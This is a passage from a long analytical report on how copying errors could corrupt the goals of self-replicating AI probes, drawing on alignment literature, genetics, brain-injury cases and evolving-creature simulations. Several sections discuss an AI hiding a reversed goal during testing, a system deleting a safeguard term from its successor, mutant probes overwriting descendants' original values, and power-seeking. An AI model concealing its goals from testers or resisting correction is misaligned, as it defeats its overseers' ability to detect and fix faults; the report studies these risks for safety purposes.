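The comet-surveying probe had the same kind of weakness, because its goal file relied on the world model to define "planet". An error of reference is damage to the world model that changes what a term in the goal refers to. The bits that define the goal's terms are therefore part of the target, wherever the designers stored them.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) studied a deliberate version of this problem, in which an agent replaces the world model that gives its goal meaning. His example agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program looked for a translation from the new squares to the old ones that made each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. The best result of ten runs matched the new right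 end to the old one, so the agent would still go to the right end.

The translation matched the middle squares of the corridor less clearly than the ends, because the agent's sensors could tell the ends apart but all the middle squares looked the same. The third new square matched the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the translated goal would have assigned full value to the new second square and about half that value to the third.

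A probe with a damaged model wouldn't attempt a translation, because it would have no sign that its model had changed. The effect of the damage depends on which part of the model is wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026) divides an agent's world model into p, which relates states of the world to observations, and T, which predicts how actions change the world. Its example of an inaccurate model is a pizza drone with a mislabelled map. An error in T would mostly make a probe clumsy, since its actions would no longer have the effects it predicted. An error in p that made the probe confuse planets with comets could leave its ability to fly and build intact. So the share of world-model errors that redirect a competent probe (s in the earlier formulas) probably depends more on how the probe recognises things than on how it predicts them.

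Some goals are much more exposed than others to changes in the AI's world model. Researchers have proposed penalizing an AI for side effects, measured against what would have happened otherwise. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the agent has to use its own world model to compute both this baseline and the deviation from it, so a change almost anywhere in the model could alter what counts as a side effect. By contrast, *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that people who care about tables and chairs can keep their values when their theory of physics changes completely, because they never defined those values in terms of particles. A designer could make a goal less exposed by stating it in high-level terms that many separate observations support.

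Defining the goal directly in terms of the agent's inputs would avoid the problem, as De Blanc notes, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change with the model. But it would also give the agent an easier way to succeed. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot whose goal is to maximise an internal count of its victories, which it could do by increasing the count without playing. A probe that maximised its survey counter could similarly increase the counter without surveying anything.

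### How much of a goal one error can destroy

A goal of ten thousand bits may be plenty for a survey mission, but designers who wanted the probes to act on human values would need many more if those values are as complicated as Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued. Suppose the values take 10⁸ bits to describe, and one error in a hundred changes them appreciably. The module would then have a million sensitive bits, as many as the more exposed of the two integrated networks in the earlier table. Both numbers are guesses, and raising one tends to lower the other, because redundancy makes a description longer but reduces the share of errors that change its meaning, whereas almost every bit matters in a highly compressed description.

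In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky went further and argued that losing a single component of human values could mean losing nearly everything. He imagined a skilled mind, without malice, that had almost all human values except boredom and would spend the rest of time repeating one ideal experience. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes a household robot, also skilled and without malice, that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but knows nothing about what the pet means to the family.

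Whether a small error does so much damage depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a fixed budget is to be divided among a hundred equally important goods. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, an equal split is best, and an agent that forgets one good and divides its share among the other ninety-nine still achieves 99.5 per cent of the original value. If total value is the product of the amounts, forgetting one good reduces it to zero. Boredom in Yudkowsky's story behaves like a factor in a product, since without it everything else is worth little. Presumably some human values are like that and others are more like terms in a sum, so his example shows that value can be fragile, but not that most errors would be ruinous.

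An error in one weight can also do more damage in a linear goal like the probe's table than in the square-root sum. A modest change in a weight moves a modest amount of the budget under the square-root rule, but in the linear table it either does nothing or switches the whole plan.

### Neighbours of the opposite goal

Some errors might lead to something worse than the destruction of what the designers valued. Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, uses the term hyperexistential risk for an outcome worse than everyone's death. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-level abilities or better, that contains an exact statement V of what people value. One small change to the design would turn an AGI that maximises V into one that maximises −V. The second AGI would pursue whatever people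 consider worst, using V as a complete description of what that is.

An obvious patch is to give the machine the goal

U = V + W

where W declares that the worst possible event is something trivial. Arbital's example is a piece of paper bearing a particular string of computed digits. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of U, the machine fills the universe with such paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The decoy would also work against extortion, since anyone who wanted to threaten the machine would threaten to produce the paper.

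Arbital then argues that the patch would fail. A machine able to revise itself would work out that the only reason anyone would make the paper is that W penalizes it. Deleting W from its successor's goal would remove the danger, so W gives the machine a reason to delete W. A second patch would make W penalize an event that people don't care about but that will happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. W's weight would have to be low enough that the machine did not spend all its effort on avoiding the event.

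Another weakness is that the decoy helps only if the error reverses the whole of U. If the error reverses V before the addition, the machine maximises W − V, so it avoids making the paper and still seeks the worst outcomes. In the probe's table, flipping a sign bit reverses only one weight, not the whole sum. Reversing all of U requires a place in the code where one bit controls the whole result, such as a stored sign for the final score or the comparison between plans. Engineers could look for such places and remove them.

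Arbital's preferred solution is never to store a description of the worst outcomes. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. People labelling examples for it would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of such a goal could still be fatal, but it would not make the machine pursue anything worse than paperclips. Arbital argues that this approach cannot rule out ordinary catastrophes, because too many nearby designs would cause them, but that few designs would lead to the worst ones, so designers can stay well away from those.

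One reader commenting on the page objects that if such a machine had to choose between everyone's death and something worse, it would have no preference, and that it wouldn't help a dying person who begged for death. Another doubts that a machine can learn what people value without learning what they hate, since finding out whether someone values freedom from pain means comparing it with pain. The first objection describes a drawback that a designer might accept. The second is harder to answer for a machine that learns human values in general, and Arbital advises against building that kind of machine first. A survey probe doesn't need knowledge of human values, which is a good reason to leave it out.

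### Whether anyone would notice

A real sign error at OpenAI led Anirandis, a user of the forum LessWrong, to ask in 2020 how likely such an outcome was. The answers in the replies to the post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, depended largely on when the error occurs and how the machine stores its goal.

One respondent put the chance at less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed, and said that in practice such a system usually fails to learn at all. The developers could also switch it off. The same respondent thought the bug possible if someone took a system that already knew a great deal and gave it an explicit goal that it followed literally, but seriously doubted that AI would be built that way. Another contributor similarly argued that a machine with a reversed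 goal might hide it during testing if it had a "capabilities module" that was complete before the goal was added, but that otherwise it would need time to learn how to deceive.

One participant lowered their estimate of the risk tenfold, from roughly one in 3,000, but still thought it deserved attention because such a bug had already occurred at a major company. According to another reply in the thread, a reversed reward function could end up in control only if the process had no checksums at all.

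Most of the reassuring points do not apply to a probe. A copying error happens after deployment, light years from any developer, in a machine whose skills are already complete. In a separated design, the new probe receives those skills along with the altered goal, so it has no early period of clumsiness that would reveal the fault. A daughter probe that trained its own network from a corrupted rule would have such a period, and it might never learn enough to leave the asteroid. Checksums still work at that distance, provided that something acts on the result.

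### Which mutants would spread

An altered goal outlasts its probe only if the probe still makes copies. If copying is a fixed routine that runs whatever the goals are, nearly every probe with an altered goal will still copy itself. If copying has its own weight, as in the table, errors in the other weights leave that weight unchanged, and mutants that stop surveying make four copies while their relatives make two. In the remaining case, the goal doesn't mention copies, and the planner builds them only because more probes would serve the goal better. A mutant then spreads only if its new goal also calls for more probes.

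Omohundro's argument suggests that most goals would lead a machine to seek resources. In the 2008 talk, he imagines a mutation that turns a book-loving agent into one that wants to burn books. Although their goals are opposed, both agents need matter, energy, space and time, as would an agent with almost any other goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that such agents would have a reason to explore outer space early, because most resources are there, and that copying themselves would help protect them against destruction. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

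Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved part of this as a theorem. Let u be the best result an agent can achieve without taking anything from a region it is indifferent to. If the agent can exploit that region without lasting loss and use what it gains to achieve a result better than u, then every optimal strategy exploits the region. A mutant that wants only to keep its telescope pointed at one planet may already have everything it needs, in which case more metal would not improve on u and the theorem would not apply. But a strict maximiser might still build spares to raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent. A machine with this goal would reliably leave the region alone only if it stopped once its result was good enough.

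Goals that give little weight to the future would also rarely lead a machine to produce a new generation, which takes about 1,000 years by Kowald's figures. If the value of a result falls by 1 per cent for each year of delay, a result 1,000 years away counts for about one part in 23,000 of its full value. Almost any use of metal at the present star would be worth more than that. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some rarer exceptions, such as a goal of using as few resources as possible.

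Philosophers have questioned how much the thesis predicts even when it is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that part of it is true and important, but argues that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, there may be no answer to whether two copies or one much larger telescope would give a probe more power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that seeking some power is a far weaker claim than seeking catastrophic power. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and almost none try to rule the world. This is a strong objection to arguments that any capable AI will try to take over. It is less reassuring here, because a mutant probe doesn't need to seek more power than its parent did. It only needs to keep making two copies at each star.

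Random errors also start from a goal that already leads to copying and usually change one part of it. Most mutants should therefore be more inclined to copy than a machine with a randomly chosen goal.

A mutant with a long-term goal would then have reason to protect it. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system, and expects capable agents to store it redundantly and check it for errors. Those precautions help the original mission only until an error gets past them. After that, a mutant that checks its daughters' priorities against its own will overwrite any that have reverted to the original values.

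## Evidence from genes, brain injury and drugs

When an AI's goals are stored in a separate table of priorities, engineers can flip its bits one at a time and work out what each error does. Nobody can yet do that for a system whose goals aren't stored separately, but biology offers a rough substitute. A genome passes its copying errors on to later generations and builds both an animal's abilities and its appetites. Geneticists have broken thousands of genes to see the effects, and neurologists have described patients whose desires changed after an injury, a disease or a new prescription.

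### How many traits one gene affects

A mutation can change an animal's goals alone only if it has few effects on other traits. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, call a genome modular when its pleiotropic effects fall mainly among traits that serve the same function. In such a genome, a gene for one part of the eye may affect the rest of the eye but will rarely affect a leg. Their example is the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. When experimenters switched it on in the wrong tissues, the flies grew complete eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, and these eyes responded electrically to light. Switching on one gene changed where eyes grew but left the process of building them almost unchanged.

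Modularity helps a species to evolve, because selection can improve one function without spoiling the others. Wagner and Altenberg quote the biologist John Bonner, who thought that a change confined to one network of genes had a much better chance of being viable. The same independence is a risk in a probe. If the goal is independent of navigation, an error in the goal is more likely to leave a machine that still works but pursues the wrong goal.

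*Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity* (Wang, Liao and Zhang, 2010) compiled data on yeast, nematode worms and mice in which experimenters had disabled or suppressed single genes, to find out how far real genomes behave this way. The table gives the medians from the summary in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023).

| Organism and kind of trait | Traits examined | Median number affected by one gene |
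|---|---|---|
| Yeast, cell shape | 279 | 7 (2%) |
| Yeast, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Yeast, physiological functions | 120 | 1 (1%) |
| Worm, early embryo | 44 | 4 (9%) |
| Mouse, body form and physiology | 308 | 6 (2%) |

In every case, most genes affected a few traits and a few genes affected many. The links between genes and traits also clustered into modules far more than in networks that Wang and colleagues rewired at random. Human data, which come from natural genetic variation rather than disabled genes, look similar. Across 558 traits, the median gene with any detectable effect influenced five, although two genes influenced 123 each.

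Researchers dispute how low these numbers are. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, object that the yeast counts leave out 1,105 genes whose deletion kills the cell. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so adding those genes gives the distribution a second peak at the maximum. The growth data record only differences between normal and unusual conditions, so a mutant that grows slowly everywhere scores zero. Small effects also escape detection. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 defects per gene in the worm data and considered that low, while *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* (Zou and colleagues, 2008) arrived at seven from the same data and concluded that pleiotropy was extensive.

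Zhang accepts that the counts could be too low. But he rejects the stronger claim that every gene affects every trait, because its defenders can always blame a negative result on too small an experiment.

A yeast cell that dies is like a probe that never leaves the asteroid. Whether to include the lethal deletions depends on the question, because leaving them out gives a fair picture of the survivors but makes errors in general look less harmful than they are.

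Even if most genes affect few traits, an error that changes a probe's goals could still be likely to damage at least one of its skills. Suppose the probe needs fifty separate skills, and the error has a 2 per cent chance of damaging each one, in line with the yeast median. All fifty then survive in 36 per cent of cases. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* gives a higher average for yeast, 21.6 traits out of 253, or 8.5 per cent, because a few genes affect very many traits. At that rate, all fifty skills survive in only about 1 per cent of cases. The average may be the better guide, since a gene with many effects is more likely to be among those that affect any particular motive. Modularity makes it more likely that all fifty survive, because it concentrates the damage in a few related skills.

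The figures for yeast, worms and mice mostly come from disabling or suppressing a whole gene, which is a much larger error than a single wrong letter. Paaby and Rockman point out that a smaller mutation may disable only one of a gene's several functions. Two traits that share a gene therefore won't necessarily fail together.

### Single genes that change what an animal seeks

*The Orthologue of the Fruitfly Sex Behaviour Gene Fruitless in the Mosquito* reports that one protein made by the fruit fly gene *fruitless* has a key role in male sexual behaviour, while others serve general development. About 2,000 of a male's neurons, or roughly 2 per cent, make the male protein, according to *The role of fruitless in specifying courtship behaviors across divergent Drosophila species*. Males without this protein do not court females. Weaker mutations disrupt individual steps of courtship, or make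 males court less often and court either sex.

Experimenters have also made the opposite change by giving females the male protein. *The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate* reports that these females perform many of the male's courtship steps, though less often than males do, and never attempt to copulate. *Fruitless mutant male mosquitoes gain attraction to human odor* reports that male mosquitoes without a working *fruitless* gene are drawn to a smell that normally attracts females looking for blood. Male mosquitoes don't drink blood, so the mutation apparently gave them an aim they have no use for.

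Some of these changes may be mistakes about the world, not changes of aim. Certain chemicals on male flies normally repel other males. *Intense light unleashes male–male courtship behaviour in wild-type Drosophila* describes how males court one another when the neurons that detect those chemicals don't work. Intense light has the same effect on males with no mutation. A male that cannot tell the sexes apart may have the same goal as other males, like a probe that eats other probes because it mistakes them for asteroids. The females that court are harder to explain this way, because courting is not a goal females normally have.

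Mice provide a cleaner test of general ability. Brown, Ye and colleagues (1996), in *A Defect in Nurturing in Mice Lacking the Immediate Early Gene fosB*, bred mice without a working copy of *fosB*, a gene that neurons switch on in response to stimulation. Mutant mothers investigated their newborn pups but largely failed to gather them up and keep them warm, and most of the pups died. The mutants did as well as normal mice on the experimenters' tests of learning and the senses. Brown and colleagues traced the defect to the preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus essential for parental care. But the gene has other effects. A year later, Hiroi and colleagues found that cocaine increased movement more in mice without the gene than in normal mice, and was more rewarding to them.

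The best-known claim of this kind concerns voles, and part of it has not held up. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, which is rare among mammals. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) summarises the older evidence that the hormone oxytocin is responsible. Infusing it into a female's brain makes her prefer her partner to a stranger, and blocking it with a drug prevents the preference from forming. There is similar evidence in males for a related hormone, vasopressin. Lim and colleagues reported in 2004 that male meadow voles, which are normally promiscuous, came to prefer their partners after a virus delivered extra copies of the vasopressin receptor gene to the forebrain.

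A direct genetic test then contradicted the claim about oxytocin. Two groups used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to breed prairie voles that had no oxytocin receptor. After living with a partner for a week, these voles still preferred that partner. The experimenters call this a surprise in *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*. The result does not contradict the vasopressin findings. The field has not fully taken it into account. For example, *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* (2026) still presents pair bonding as reliant on oxytocin.

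One possible explanation is that a vole born without the receptor develops another route to the same attachment, whereas a drug acts on an adult brain that already depends on the receptor. If so, the effect of an error depends on whether it is present while the system develops. A probe that copied its finished weights would give its offspring no chance to compensate for an error, but a probe that trained each one from scratch might give them that chance.

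### People whose motives changed

In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had a benign brain tumour removed when he was 35. The surgeons also removed much of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides. His IQ afterwards was still far above average, but he went bankrupt in a venture with a partner his family had warned him about, lost one job after another and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. Saver and Damasio later tested his social knowledge and found that he could propose solutions to awkward situations, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas as well as healthy people.

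Later experiments suggest that his kind of injury damages judgement too, although he sounds like a case of changed values and intact skill. Bechara and colleagues (1997) asked ten healthy volunteers and six patients with similar damage to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but led to heavy losses, while the other two paid less but produced a net gain. The healthy players moved to the better decks, most of them before they could say why. The patients didn't, and three of the six kept drawing from the bad decks even after working out which they were. Their knowledge had stopped guiding their choices, though they had no new wish to lose money. A probe with the same fault would waste its metal and fail to conquer anything.

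Some evidence points to a shift in values themselves. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. When the only way to save several lives was to harm one person directly, in a way most people find repugnant, the ventromedial patients approved of doing so much more often than the other groups. The groups gave similar answers on the other dilemmas. However, the difference was in what the patients endorsed on paper, and six people is a very small group.

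The timing of the injury also seems to matter. Anderson and colleagues (1999) examined two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both scored normally on tests of basic intellectual ability, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. EVR had learned moral rules before his injury and could still recite them, while these two had apparently never learned them. Likewise, an error in a rule that trains a probe's offspring could affect them more deeply than the same error would affect a probe that had finished training.

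#### Frontotemporal dementia

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia usually begins in middle age and kills nerve cells in the frontal and temporal lobes. Patients often lose their inhibitions or their sympathy for others while their memory and sense of space are still fairly good. Mendez and colleagues (2005) found antisocial acts in 16 of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia, compared with 2 of 28 with Alzheimer's disease. Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at one clinic for criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness. They found it in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioural variant (37 per cent) and in 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's (8 per cent).

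These patients are unskilled offenders. Their typical acts include theft, traffic violations and unwanted sexual advances, often with no attempt at concealment. Doctors diagnose the disease partly by poor planning and judgement. The patients Mendez and colleagues interviewed knew that what they had done was wrong and said they regretted it, but did nothing about the consequences.

The order in which a dementia damages values and skills reflects where in the brain it begins, so it doesn't show that values tolerate less damage than skills do. Alzheimer's disease, for example, usually destroys memory first and leaves manners in place for years. An error spread evenly through a network's weights has no starting point that would determine such an order.

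#### Drugs that bring on gambling

Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, restore movement in people with Parkinson's disease but can also produce compulsions. In 3,090 patients at North American clinics, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found a compulsion to gamble, shop, eat or have sex in 17.1 per cent of those on an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not on one. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports pathological gambling in 1.7 to 6.1 per cent of people with Parkinson's, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the general public. The gambling surprised clinicians at first, because people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being cautious and punctual.

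Estimates of how common these disorders are vary widely with the definition. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, cite studies with rates from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one impulse control behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients, but it also counted obsessive hobbies and overuse of the medication. Only 4.2 per cent reported pathological gambling. Most of these behaviours were more common among people taking an agonist than among those who had stopped.

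*Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinically Defined Parkinson's Disease* mentions one study that found no correlation between dopamine agonists and compulsions. Doctors also prescribe agonists more readily to younger patients, and early onset of Parkinson's is itself a risk factor for compulsions, as is a history of alcohol or drug abuse. But the same compulsions occur in people who take these drugs for restless legs, so Parkinson's alone cannot explain them.

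Compulsive gambling probably comes closer than brain injury to the competent pursuit of a new goal. A person who conceals debts, finds money and gets to the casino every evening is planning well. But *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard definition as a failure to resist impulses despite severe consequences. On that definition, the person still has their old goals, but impulses override them. Someone who saw only the person's behaviour would have trouble telling this from a change of goals.

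An agonist also differs from a mutation because it changes no stored information, and its effect often fades when the patient stops taking it. It acts on the same kinds of receptor wherever they occur, like an error in one scaling factor that a program applies to many calculations. Evidently, such a general disturbance can make a few rewards more attractive while leaving most of a person's abilities intact.

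### A steering part and a learning part

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed an account of the brain that would explain why motives and abilities sometimes change independently of each other. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume. It contains almost no useful knowledge at birth and acquires its skills and its model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. It generates hunger, pain and social drives, and it sends the learning subsystem signals that determine which thoughts and actions the person repeats.

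If Byrnes is right, a person is partly a separated design. A mutation in the steering circuits could give a child unusual drives, and the learning subsystem would become good at satisfying them. The *fosB* mice fit this account well, because their defect was in the hypothalamus and they learned normally.

EVR fits Byrnes's account less neatly, because his injury was in the cortex and so in the learning part, but the account does allow for this. Byrnes distinguishes goals from drives. The learning part acquires goals, such as a plan to keep a job or repay a friend, under the influence of the drives. It also contains predictors, which he calls thought assessors, that estimate what a thought would mean for the steering circuits. They resemble the trainable critic in LeCun's architecture, and damage to them could misdirect a person whose innate drives were unchanged. Such damage corresponds to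 *s* in the earlier formulas, the share of errors in the capability module that redirect the machine, and in people this share seems to be well above zero.

Other researchers dispute that the cortex starts out nearly empty. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, argue that the cortex probably performs many different kinds of computation rather than one general learning procedure. Byrnes replies that genes can specify varied wiring and learning rules without specifying any content. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, also objects that many animals do complicated things with hardly any time to learn them, so the genome must specify much of their ability.

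If Byrnes places some of that competence in the brainstem, then the steering subsystem is not a pure goal module. The brainstem also controls breathing, wakefulness and eye-movement reflexes. Damage there often causes coma or death and seldom changes a person's values. Even if steering circuits occupy only 4 per cent of the brain, the part where an error would change only motives must be smaller.

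### How often random damage changes motives

The *fosB* mice show that an error can remove a major motive and leave learning and the senses intact. The human cases show that something close to this can happen in adults, usually with some loss of judgement. None of these cases shows how often damage is this selective. Doctors write up patients like EVR because they are unusual, and don't publish a case study of every patient whose frontal injury left him forgetful and slow. Genetics has a similar bias. Huang and Dierick (2022), in *The need for unbiased genetic screens to dissect aggression in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that most discoveries about aggression in flies did not come from screens, in which researchers damage many genes without choosing them for a suspected role and then see which ones affect the behaviour.

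Existing screens suggest that mutations in many different genes can alter a motive. Trudy Mackay and her colleagues inserted a piece of mobile DNA at various places in the fly genome and tested the resulting lines. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, the insertions changed aggression in 35 per cent of the lines screened, the startle response in 37 per cent, resistance to starvation in 41 per cent and behaviour towards smells in 5.6 per cent. Edwards, Zwarts and colleagues (2009) titled their study of aggression *Mutations in many genes affect aggressive behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*.

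If values in a neural network were like aggression in a fly, errors in many places could shift them, and the integrated design would be more exposed than the modular one. The comparison is imperfect because a fly that fights more often has not acquired a new goal, and because an insertion can disable a whole gene, a far larger error than a flipped bit. The percentages also don't show how many of the more aggressive or more placid flies were otherwise normal, and so equivalent to goal-only mutants.

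War wounds are the closest human equivalent to random damage. Grafman and colleagues (1996) compared 279 American veterans who had penetrating head injuries from Vietnam with 57 uninjured veterans, and asked their families about aggressive and violent behaviour. Veterans with ventromedial frontal injuries scored higher than those with injuries elsewhere or none, although most of the aggression was verbal. The total size of the wound did not affect the scores. A stray fragment therefore seems to alter social behaviour mainly when it passes through a few particular regions, so the chance of this happening depends largely on how much of the brain those regions occupy.

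## Experiments with evolving programs and simulated creatures

The designer of a simulated creature decides which bits of its genome code for goals and which for behaviour, whereas nobody can say exactly which part of a fly's genome or a veteran's brain stores a motive. At the start of the 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman of Bellcore, an American telephone research company, built simulated creatures that inherit their goals separately from their behaviour, so a copying error can alter one without the other.

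### Creatures that inherit their goals

Ackley and Littman (1992) asked in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* whether creatures could learn with only natural selection as feedback. Their world is a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that each creature has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the creature sees and the state of its body, and returns one number for how good the situation is. The action network takes in similar information and selects one of the four neighbouring squares to move to. A creature inherits both networks. Learning changes the action network during the creature's life, but the evaluation network stays as it was at birth.

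After each move, the learning rule compares the evaluation network's rating of the new situation with its rating of the previous one. The program then adjusts the action network, making the same move more likely in similar situations if the rating rose and less likely if it fell. The adjusted network chooses the next move, and the creature gradually learns behaviour that leads to situations its inherited evaluation network rates highly.

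Selection happens through survival and reproduction, with no outside judge scoring the creatures. A creature dies if it runs out of energy or a carnivore kills it. Once it has stored enough energy, it reproduces by copying its genome, with occasional mutations, or by mixing it with a neighbour's. The offspring start from the inherited weights, without anything the parent learned. The evaluation network is therefore the kind of goal module that matters when each new probe trains its own network from a stored rule.

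The goal module is also large relative to the rest of the genome. According to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, the genome codes 84 weights of four bits each, or 336 bits in total. The evaluation network has one output and the action network has two, so if both receive the same inputs, the goals take up a third of the genome, or 112 bits. In the earlier worked example, the probe's goal module was only a hundred-millionth the size of the integrated network.

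Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and published their code, which makes it possible to follow a mutation through the learning rule. In their version, a plant three squares away gives an input of 0.67, and a plant two squares away gives 0.83. If the evaluation network has a weight of 3 on that input and nothing else changes, a step towards the plant raises the total behind the rating by half a point, and the creature learns to approach food. If a mutation turns the weight into −3, the same step lowers the total by half a point, and the creature learns to avoid food. Its senses and its learning rule work as well as before. This is a clear case of a goal-only mutation, but it isn't viable, because the creature starves.

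### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one or the other. They also ran two other groups, one with fixed random weights and one that moved at random. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both abilities survived longest on average, followed closely by those that could only learn. Those that could only evolve did much worse.

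Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the original for reporting no measures of variation or statistical tests, and for leaving out many of the settings. They ran 4,000 trials per group, ending each after 2,000 time steps if any creature was still alive.

| Group (neural networks) | Mean survival, in steps | Populations still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
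| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |

The first three groups finished in the same order as in the original. Evolution without learning did even worse than random wandering, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow few generations for selection to remove harmful mutations.

The learning-only result is more useful for estimating how often an altered goal still works. Selection could not improve these creatures' evaluation networks over generations, yet their populations outlasted those with fixed weights by about 109 steps on average. *GAs in Scientific Models* interprets the original results as showing that a good evaluation function is easier to specify than a good action function. If so, many goals would be good enough to keep a learner alive, and f, the share of goal errors that leave a working goal,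 could be fairly high. But the survival times don't measure the share of goals that worked, because a trial lasts until the last creature dies, and a few creatures with lucky goals could keep a population going while the rest starved.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of explicit rules. With both learning and evolution switched on, the rule-based populations survived 202 steps longer than the neural ones. Writing goals as readable rules apparently doesn't have to make a creature less capable. The experiment didn't compare the effects of mutations on rules and on network weights, which would have been more relevant to this report's question.

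### When behaviour no longer needs the goal

Ackley and Littman also looked at which genes selection was preserving. As in Kimura's neutral theory, harmless changes accumulate faster than harmful ones, so the number of substitutions at each position in the genome roughly shows which inherited information the creatures still depend on.

Ackley and Littman applied this to the genes concerned with approaching food. In early generations, the evaluation genes (roughly, "being near food is good") stayed fairly constant across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Creatures had to learn to approach food, and without the right evaluation they would learn the wrong thing. In later generations, creatures were born with a tendency to approach food, so the starting weights stayed constant and the evaluation genes varied. Ackley and Littman interpreted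 this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a species first survives by learning a behaviour and later evolves to be born with it.

One well-adapted population survived for more than three million steps, far beyond the original time limit. It showed an effect that Ackley and Littman call shielding, in which well-adapted inborn behaviour protects badly adapted goals from selection. For example, a creature that flees carnivores from birth could also inherit an evaluation network that rates being near a carnivore as good, but it would seldom get close enough to learn from that mistaken rating. Shielding presumably works less well for food, since a creature that approaches plants every day but rates being near them as bad would be discouraged each time and might eventually unlearn the habit.

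Ackley and Littman connect shielding with the population's eventual extinction, but this is the history of only one population. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these runs or measured its strength. The 2026 reconstruction doesn't settle the matter because its trials were far too short for shielding to appear.

Shielding could also let the dormant errors described earlier build up in a probe's training rule. Selection does not preserve the rule while probes only copy their finished weights, so a generation that had to retrain might use a rule that had been gathering errors for thousands of copies.

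Decay of this kind could begin sooner in probes than it did in the simulated creatures. A probe that copies its finished weights passes on what it has learned, whereas Ackley and Littman's creatures had to evolve each inborn habit. The original rule can therefore become unnecessary after a single generation of probes. Ackley and Littman tried inheritance of learned skills in a separate experiment with about a million simulated individuals. The *Out of Control* chapter *Artificial Evolution* reports that this method found solutions almost twice as good as ordinary evolution did on the complicated problems they examined.

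The chapter also describes how Ackley edited some evolved genomes by hand to make the creatures exploit resources they had overlooked. The edited creatures flourished individually, but their populations stayed small, and he doubted that the species would last more than 300 generations. A mutant that performs well on its own may therefore still leave a weak lineage, so testing one altered probe at one star would not show how far its descendants would spread.

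### Goals that serve survival

These creatures are far simpler than a probe. Their goals also had an advantage that most useful goals would lack. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs. Those two quantities determine which creatures die and which reproduce, so evolution only had to produce a network that rated more of each as better. Valuing something else directly reduced a creature's chances of surviving and reproducing.

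A survey mission would not have this protection, because a probe that stops surveying has an advantage in copying itself. In Ackley and Littman's runs, the evaluation genes varied only after inborn behaviour had made them unnecessary, but a probe's survey goal could drift from the first generation.

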